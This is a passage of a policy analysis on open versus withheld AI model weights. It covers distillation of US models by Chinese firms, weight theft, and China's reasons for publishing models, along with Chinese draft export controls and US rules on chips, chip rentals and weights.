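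In the model, adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. This assumption fits the current situation badly, because when a Chinese company publishes strong weights, both groups get them on the same day. Hugging Face's staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion because it was already available to everyone. Chinese releases therefore weaken both the case for withholding American weights and the complaint that withholding leaves defenders with nothing.

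### Whether defenders can use a head start

Giving defenders the model first seems an obvious compromise, and it is the best policy at Commey's baseline. It works only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ (mu) and the head start lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

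Suppose, as a deliberately bad case, that defenders need two years on average (μ of 0.5) and the adversary needs three months (λ of 4). A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only slightly more often, in one case in nine. With the baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months, the same one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

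Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. In their game, a laboratory decides when to release a new model, and an attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Giving both sides a better model speeds them up, but the attacker still finishes first. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34.

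If only the defender has Mythos Preview at first, the frequency falls back to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for that model would be 24 weeks. For each of the four model upgrades they studied, giving defenders some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws. Some practical evidence also supports a head start. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

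The length of the head start is much less certain than its value. The length was 12 weeks when the game had one software flaw and 24 when it had two. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulated the panel of five experts who supplied the success rates for each step. The game also assumes that the attacker gets the new capability only when the laboratory releases it, which leaves out substitutes.

That omission matters because, under Commey's formula, a 168-day head start succeeds about 58% of the time at the baseline rates and 37% if the adversary needs only three months on average. Z.ai apparently needed five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, slightly less than the recommended 168 days.

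### Why a country that is behind may publish

The supply of foreign substitutes for withheld models depends partly on the AI race. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a contest in which companies or countries choose whether to open their models in *Why Open Source?*. Each cares about its lead over its best competitor. Opening a model brings its owner outside improvements and a better reputation, but competitors can also learn from it.

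Suppose a leader has 10 points of AI capability and a follower has 6. If the follower opens its model, it might gain 1 point from outside contributions while the leader, which has little to learn from the model, gains only 0.5. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.5. If the leader opens its model, it might gain 1 point and give the follower 2, which cuts its lead from 4 to 3. Because the gap narrows in both cases, the follower has a reason to publish its model and the leader has a reason to withhold its own.

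Mladenovic and colleagues model scientific progress and leave out misuse, but their result shows a problem with treating restriction as one country's decision. When the leading country withholds its weights, the countries behind it still have a reason to publish theirs, and every other state can use those instead.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

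According to the advisory, the companies got around American restrictions on access from China through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot then published. If so, some of a closed American model's skills ended up in weights that anyone could download.

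The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, but the scale alone can't support that conclusion. Ten attempts by one model at the UK institute's simulated network could use up to a billion tokens, and developers train large models on trillions. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, depending on what the examples contained and how the companies used them.

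Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out until later that year. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, though the dates would still be wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence. These errors are a reason not to rely on every item in the lists, but they don't refute the main accusation.

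Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and use it in training repeatedly.

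AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had also trained Chinese defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Unlike the ChatBIT researchers, who needed Meta's published weights, these groups got useful training material from companies that had kept their weights private.

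Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who knew of the talks. AsiaOne notes that distillation isn't illegal and is common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict building competitors with their models' outputs.

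The larger dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The same US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question. The second account is more plausible as a description of how models get built, because distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and training the new model still takes a lot of compute. Even so, distillation could have narrowed the gap by several months.

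A useful test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies tighten access. The agencies recommended sharing intelligence about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Neither measure requires a change in policy on weights, but altering answers could also give bad ones to legitimate customers whom a provider mistakes for distillers.

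### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights could give a state more than any other way of obtaining a model. A distilled model has only some of the original's skills and a foreign release usually lags behind, whereas a stolen copy has all of the original's skills. The stolen model might even be one its developer considers too dangerous to release. Withholding a model therefore makes its weights more attractive to steal.

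OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies, appear poorly protected against governments trying to steal their model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of both companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed them at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of how well a developer protects its weights, created by RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

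EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3, which means they may not be safe from well-organised criminals either.

The companies evidently take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, told reporters that large technology firms were now targeted "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits from such fears, but the security reviews also suggest that the threat is serious.

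Public evidence shows weak defences and attempted espionage, but no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer whose weights are copied still has the originals and may never notice the theft. It would be reasonable to assume that theft accounts for a real but unknown share of λ for China, and probably a smaller share for states with fewer skilled hackers.

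### Which rivals withholding delays

**China** has all five routes. If the four-to-seven-month lag on hacking roughly measures its average wait for a substitute, its λ is between about 1.7 and 3, well above Commey's baseline. In the model, China's net gain from a published American frontier system would then be most of the system's usefulness after one month, but only 5% to 18% after a year. The calculation is rough because the release dates of Chinese models don't show when a Chinese agency could first do the same work.

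So withholding weights probably delays China by months. Commey's model covers a single AI system, but American companies keep producing new ones. If they withhold the weights of each, China could stay several months behind for as long as the Americans keep improving. How much this helps depends on what the United States does with the time. Defenders could, for example, use five months to patch important software before an equally capable Chinese model appears. If distillation is a large part of China's λ, American companies also shorten their own lead whenever they sell access to a new model.

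**North Korea and Iran** depend mostly on downloading what Chinese companies publish. American companies can withhold their own weights, but both countries will get a comparable model when a Chinese developer releases one, if they have enough chips to run it. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, four times the practical minimum for a compressed model of that size. A chip shortage could therefore delay both countries long after they download the weights.

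Because Iran and North Korea rely on one supplier, China, they are much easier to delay than China is, but mainly through decisions made there. If Chinese releases contribute 2 per year to λ, the rate at which each country obtains advanced models, and all other routes contribute 0.2, the average wait is about five and a half months. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, it would rise to five years. These rates are invented, and North Korea's hackers might steal models more often than assumed here. Still, US restrictions alone would delay either country much less than restrictions that Chinese developers also adopted.

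**Small criminal groups** can't train a frontier model, and most couldn't steal one from a company at level 3. Commey treats the λ of such attackers as close to zero, so release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness. Withholding the first model with a dangerous new skill should therefore delay criminals more than it delays any state with good hackers. The delay ends once a comparable open model appears, because criminals can then rent access to it without owning the hardware, as the attacker in the South Korean bank breaches probably did.

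Safeguards might deter some of these groups even on published models. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. That looks optimistic for a popular model, because once one person removes the safeguards, everyone else can download the altered copy.

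## Why China publishes its models and where it is drawing limits

Iran, North Korea and most criminal groups depend on China for the strongest models they can download, so it matters why Chinese companies publish their models and whether they will continue. Publishing helps the companies cope with a shortage of chips and with the distrust of many foreign customers. The Chinese government has its own reasons for allowing it. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls that would cover the country's best models, but under the draft, publishing the weights would be one of the easier ways to send a model abroad.

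### Compute and domestic chips

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. America's four biggest technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents invested under $40 billion between them. Liang's estimate is much longer than the lag of three to ten months found in tests of open models. But those tests only measure what a finished model can do, while compute also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

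Publishing eases the shortage partly because outsiders improve the model at their own expense. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 modified versions on a public leaderboard. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. The advantage was largest for models under 10 billion parameters and shrank as models grew. Outside help therefore probably adds little to a model with trillions of parameters, which few people can afford to fine-tune.

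The larger benefit is that other companies supply the chips to run the model. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a developer with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and answering its current users. Once the weights are public, hosting companies anywhere can serve those users instead. Moonshot has sought a share of the revenue from such hosts, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. Revenue sharing lets a developer earn something from customers it could not have served itself.

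Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei's engineers can take a popular open model and tune their chips and software to run it well. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. Liang said domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" CUDA's advantage, though matching one Nvidia chip took four of Huawei's and production was still limited.

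This gives Beijing a stronger reason to favor open weights than it gives DeepSeek to publish them, since DeepSeek could share its weights with Huawei privately. Publishing them lets smaller chipmakers do the same work without a partnership and lets their customers test the results.

### Users and influence abroad

Chinese models had spread widely by 2026. Downloads of Chinese open models first overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite the research institute RAND and *MIT Technology Review*. They also cite a March 2026 report from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at more than 100,000. That made Qwen the largest model family on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme and Rio de Janeiro's city government each built a recent model on Qwen.

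These numbers overstate everyday use. One company's servers may download the same file many times, and many of the 100,000 derivatives are probably experiments that nobody uses. Research papers provide a useful check. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers and found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates.

US patents, by contrast, rarely mention Chinese models, though they often mention ChatGPT and Llama. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. But timing may explain some of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular later than ChatGPT and Llama.

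Some Chinese scholars openly expect this spread to increase China's influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, calls the approach "using technology to carry rules". He argues that countries that adopt free Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Cheung and Wang quote him as evidence of the conditions attached to China's offer, but he is an academic describing what he hopes will happen. Singapore uses Qwen, for example, but that doesn't show it has adopted any Chinese rule.

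American restrictions have helped Chinese companies promote their downloadable models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, according to an essay in Lawfare. Such a model could appeal even to foreign customers who did not trust China, because no government could switch it off.

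### Offline use by the government and the military

Ministries, banks and military units in China have the same reason as those in other countries to prefer a model they can run offline. Gu Lingyun of Peking University has described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Cheung and Wang explain that a closed Chinese model would keep data in the country and allow official oversight, but an agency that depends on it could still lose access.

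There is less evidence of actual military use. Just Security published an article asserting that China's military has adopted these models, which fits the earlier work on ChatBIT. But adoption can mean anything from using an office assistant to using a system for choosing targets.

Offline use explains why Chinese agencies want model weights, but it is a weaker explanation for why companies publish them. The Chinese government could obtain a model from a domestic developer under a private contract, or demand one. But publication saves thousands of local offices and state-owned firms from negotiating for a model.

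### What the companies gain

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview that Zhipu's leaders had realised a company could win attention by publishing a model and still earn money by hosting it. He compared this to making the cake bigger before taking a bite. Li also said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access through the company's own servers, so Zhipu had to publish its model to reach them.

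Large companies with other sources of income have less to gain from publishing their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has the machines to serve its own users and can sell other services to people who come for the model. In January 2026, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about the income from hosted access.

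Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing weights since then. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers but published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. In mid-November 2026, Bloomberg reported the launch of Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba has not released. Startups such as Moonshot and Zhipu, which have less computing power and smaller reputations, have published weights more consistently.

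### Whether American controls made China more open

If chip shortages encourage openness, US export controls may have helped to create the open Chinese models that now worry Washington. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They counted forks, which are copies that developers make of someone else's project in order to use or change it, in the weeks around four American policy events:

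- the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking;
- the first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022;
- the expanded controls of October 2023;
- the further revision of December 2024.

For each event, the study compared Chinese with American activity, and language-model projects with other projects, using the preceding week as the baseline. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted access to advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also published relatively more papers on using less compute, for example by compressing models.

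The study's main weakness is how it separates Chinese developers from American ones. It has no record of where they were, so it relies on the time of day. Forks made up to 17:59 count as Chinese, and later ones as American. If those times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours out of 24, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Anything that excited developers worldwide would tend to raise the Chinese count more than the American one. The longer period alone would not produce a twelvefold difference, but this method makes the comparison between the two countries much less reliable than it appears.

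Other events happened close to the policy changes. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls. A rush to copy DeepSeek's code would look the same in the data as a reaction to American policy. The comparison with unrelated projects can't separate the two, because a new language model mostly affects language-model projects.

The figures on research papers have a similar limitation. They track the gap between the number of Chinese and American papers on each topic, so general growth in Chinese AI research could widen the gap even if researchers' priorities hadn't changed.

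Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. It also concerns developers who copied open projects, whereas the policy question is why companies published models. The companies' own accounts suggest that the controls contributed, because a firm with plenty of chips would have less need for others to host its models. But Meta published Llama without a chip shortage, and Zhipu changed course after a rival's success rather than a new American rule. Controls probably made openness more attractive to Chinese firms that already had other reasons to choose it.

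### Xi's speech and the ministry's meetings

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a promise that Chinese models would stay open, because the second of Xi's four points called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Xi ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source had already appeared in China's 2017 national AI plan.

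Officials were already discussing restrictions by then. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts a 7 July Reuters report that China was considering export controls on AI models. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

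Legal scholars had been working on a less drastic approach. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source technology into three tiers:

| Technology | Chen's proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file a notice with regulators |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
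| Core technology bearing on national security | No open release in principle, or only limited release under strict control |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. The condition on security flaws, read literally, would already rule out most leading Chinese models.

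### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, according to the announcement reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The 23 AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export technologies listed as "prohibited" under any circumstances, while exports of "restricted" ones are subject to official review, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains.

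The proposed prohibitions include models that provide a service after being trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. They also include high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would be restricted.

A large model's core technology would also be restricted if it meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

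- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls would therefore cover nearly all of China's leading models. The ranking condition could be awkward to apply, because a model can enter the top ten one month and drop out the next.

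The effect on a company depends on how it sends the model abroad. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports in detail the cases that the ministry's spokesperson set out.

| Way of offering a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website, app or online software | Not covered |
| A lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
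| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

Alibaba could publish a restricted model for the whole world with an automatic licence, but it would need the ministry's approval to install the same model privately on one Brazilian bank's servers. If anything, this gives companies that want foreign business a reason to publish. An American rule from January 2025, which Washington withdrew before it took effect, similarly required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones.

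CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as signalling "a potential shift" away from China's support for open models. The exemptions so far suggest that this support continues, but the draft gives officials new ways to stop a release. With an automatic licence, they would learn about a release beforehand. They could later remove open release from the list of favoured cases, or move a technology from the restricted part of the catalogue to the prohibited part, without needing a new system.

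The entries on hacking may matter sooner. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding security flaws with AI. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of both. The prohibition will hardly affect published models if officials apply it only to specialised tools. But if they apply it to any model that writes working attacks, it could end open releases of frontier models, because exporters can't get a licence for prohibited technology.

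### What happened after the announcement

The consultation closed on 15 November, but a registration requirement began on 16 October and will last until a final catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party or license it for use abroad, and before a foreign party takes over the technology's owner. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that companies must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

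Registration has not stopped major releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then proceeded with open releases and foreign licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the account 玉渊谭天. The state broadcaster CCTV runs the account and had an interest in calming the industry, but other evidence supports the commentary. Nineteen days after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

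The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had itself removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model with the rest. Filtering has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill back has to supply the removed material.

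A month after the draft, Alibaba, one of the companies the ministry had called in, decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Informal pressure is possible, but a commercial explanation fits better, since the draft would make publication easy and Alibaba had closed some of its best models before the ministry's meetings.

Chinese officials have been much firmer about foreigners buying AI companies. Manus, a startup that developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, and Manus announced in August that it would be independent again. 荣 sees this case as an important cause of the new controls, which would explain why they require registration when a foreign party takes control. Publishing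 a model leaves the company and its engineers in China, whereas Meta would have acquired both.

### Why Beijing has tolerated the risk

The Chinese government could stop any Chinese company from publishing a model, so it evidently considers the releases so far acceptable. Webster thinks it is unlikely to ban them out of fear that dissidents would use uncensored models. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large audience with one would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts.

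Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely trigger, but Webster argues that publishing a model adds less to that risk than it seems to, because the United States already has stronger models and other attackers need skill and computing power as well as weights. A senior engineer at Zhipu made nearly the same argument to Cheung and Wang. That argument was more convincing in the summer of 2026 than after the South Korean bank breaches, which apparently took little skill or hardware.

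Being behind also gives Beijing some warning of any dangerous new abilities, because American companies will probably discover them first. Chinese officials can then block the next Chinese release or require changes to it. The lag that the British institute measured for hacking would give them four to seven months. That warning gets shorter as Chinese companies catch up, and a China that led in AI would have much better reasons to keep its models closed.

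### State strategy or companies' response to constraint

Some analysts see open weights as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on China. An essay in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. A free model could likewise lead a country to buy Chinese cloud services and chips. Official policy partly supports this reading. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities, and the October draft promises easier technology exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai.

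But publishing weights does little to make users dependent on the supplier. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the supplier does, unlike a telephone network, which needs the supplier's spare parts and engineers. Rio de Janeiro could build its next model on an American or French one, with some retraining and testing. Dependence would have to come from the services around the model, and the adoption figures don't show how many Qwen users also buy Alibaba's cloud services.

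The companies' behaviour also doesn't look centrally planned. The state was promoting open source well before 2025, but Zhipu kept its flagship closed until R1 showed that publishing was worthwhile. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed throughout, apparently without punishment, and Alibaba has switched between open and closed flagships within a single year. How much each company publishes matches its position quite closely, and the firms that lack computing power and foreign customers publish the most.

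Commercial motives explain who publishes what better than a state strategy to create dependence does. The state has encouraged openness, used the results in its diplomacy and, since October, prepared the means to stop it. If companies publish mainly because they lack chips and paying customers, Moonshot and Zhipu should start keeping their best models closed once they have enough of both, and Beijing should let them. If Beijing instead pressed a reluctant company to publish a model it could sell profitably, that would be good evidence of a strategy to create dependence, but no such case is publicly known.

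## How the United States controls chips, weights and Chinese models

The US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but it can make future models harder to train by limiting China's access to chips, and it can decide who may use Chinese models inside the United States. In early December 2026, American rules were strict on chip exports, had recently become strict on chip rentals, and barely covered model weights. Private companies could still legally use Chinese models after a summer of debate over whether to ban them.

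| What Washington might control | Rule in early December 2026 | Legal basis | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Advanced chips need a licence for China | Export Administration Regulations | Smuggling through third countries |
| Rented chips | Chips need a licence if a foreign data centre will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | A November 2026 addition to the same regulations | Smaller rentals |
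| Closed weights | No standing rule | Orders to individual companies | Theft and distillation |
| Published weights | None | Exempt from the regulations | Anyone can download them |
| Chinese models in the United States | The Defense Department and its contractors may not use DeepSeek's models | Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Renamed models |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the export regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

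### Chip exports

BIS has mostly tightened its chip controls since October 2022, with one large exception. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. BIS now reviews these applications case by case. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume among the conditions. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

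One licence condition covers model weights. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed to BIS. Read literally, this stops Alibaba from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because Alibaba can't name everyone who will download it. The condition would then be the only American rule against Chinese open releases. It would also be very hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell which chips a company used to train a model.

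Most of the known chip leaks run through third countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operates. Some exporters seem to have thought this rule had lapsed when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain newer rules. BIS had to explain a year later that the 2023 rule still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*.

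Smugglers ignore such rules. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The House Select Committee on China says the United States has not made full use of China's weakness in chipmaking because of gaps in both policy and enforcement.

### Rented chips

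Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The chips do not have to enter China, so the older controls did not clearly cover the arrangement. BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests the push came from outside the Commerce Department.

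*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. The rule doesn't regulate renting access to chips as such.

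Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s.

That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train a frontier model, but a Chinese company could still run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on 760 chips, at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. It could also train a respectable model. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a comparable Nvidia chip, and 760 chips could supply that in five months.

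A company might also rent 700 chips in each of several data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together, so this works only if the sites stay separate. Separate sites are enough for answering customers or running hacking agents, but a large training run needs fast connections among all its chips. The rule also doesn't obviously cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese firm, because nobody exports anything. A bill that the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 would extend export controls to remote access.

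Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want next year's chips but weak for those that already have enough.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Advanced chips for a Malaysian start-up therefore need a licence, while those for a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia do not, which makes rented or downloaded Chinese technology a bit more attractive to the start-up.

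### Closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and created the first licence requirement for model weights. The licence requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes as adjustable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence.

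After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

In between, the administration used a different power to control two closed models. The export regulations allow BIS to tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic such a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way to bypass their safeguards against use for hacking. The requirement covered any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it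 switched the models off for everyone.

The legal basis was questionable. The Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, since the weights stay on the company's servers. The government's best argument is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But that would justify blocking only those answers. According to a second Lawfare article, the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters could block them.

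Commerce later eased the block on Mythos, Tech Policy Press reports, but did not settle the question. No export rule now specifically covers closed weights. A company that wanted to send its weights to a data centre abroad might still receive a letter, and stealing weights remains a crime. But the main protection is the developer's security.

### Why published weights escape export law

The export regulations do not apply to technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. Amazon therefore needed no export licence to publish Ergo's weights, even though copies may end up in Iran or North Korea.

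The exemption is much older than open-weight models. It lets scientists publish papers that foreigners might read without applying for a licence each time. It also reflects a practical limit. As Tech Policy Press notes about weights, nobody can contain a file's distribution once it is public.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the January 2025 rule for controlling closed weights but not published ones. The criticism is fair if the aim was to keep China from getting AI in general. But the strongest American models of the time were closed, so a rule against secretly transferring their weights could still have protected technology that China didn't have.

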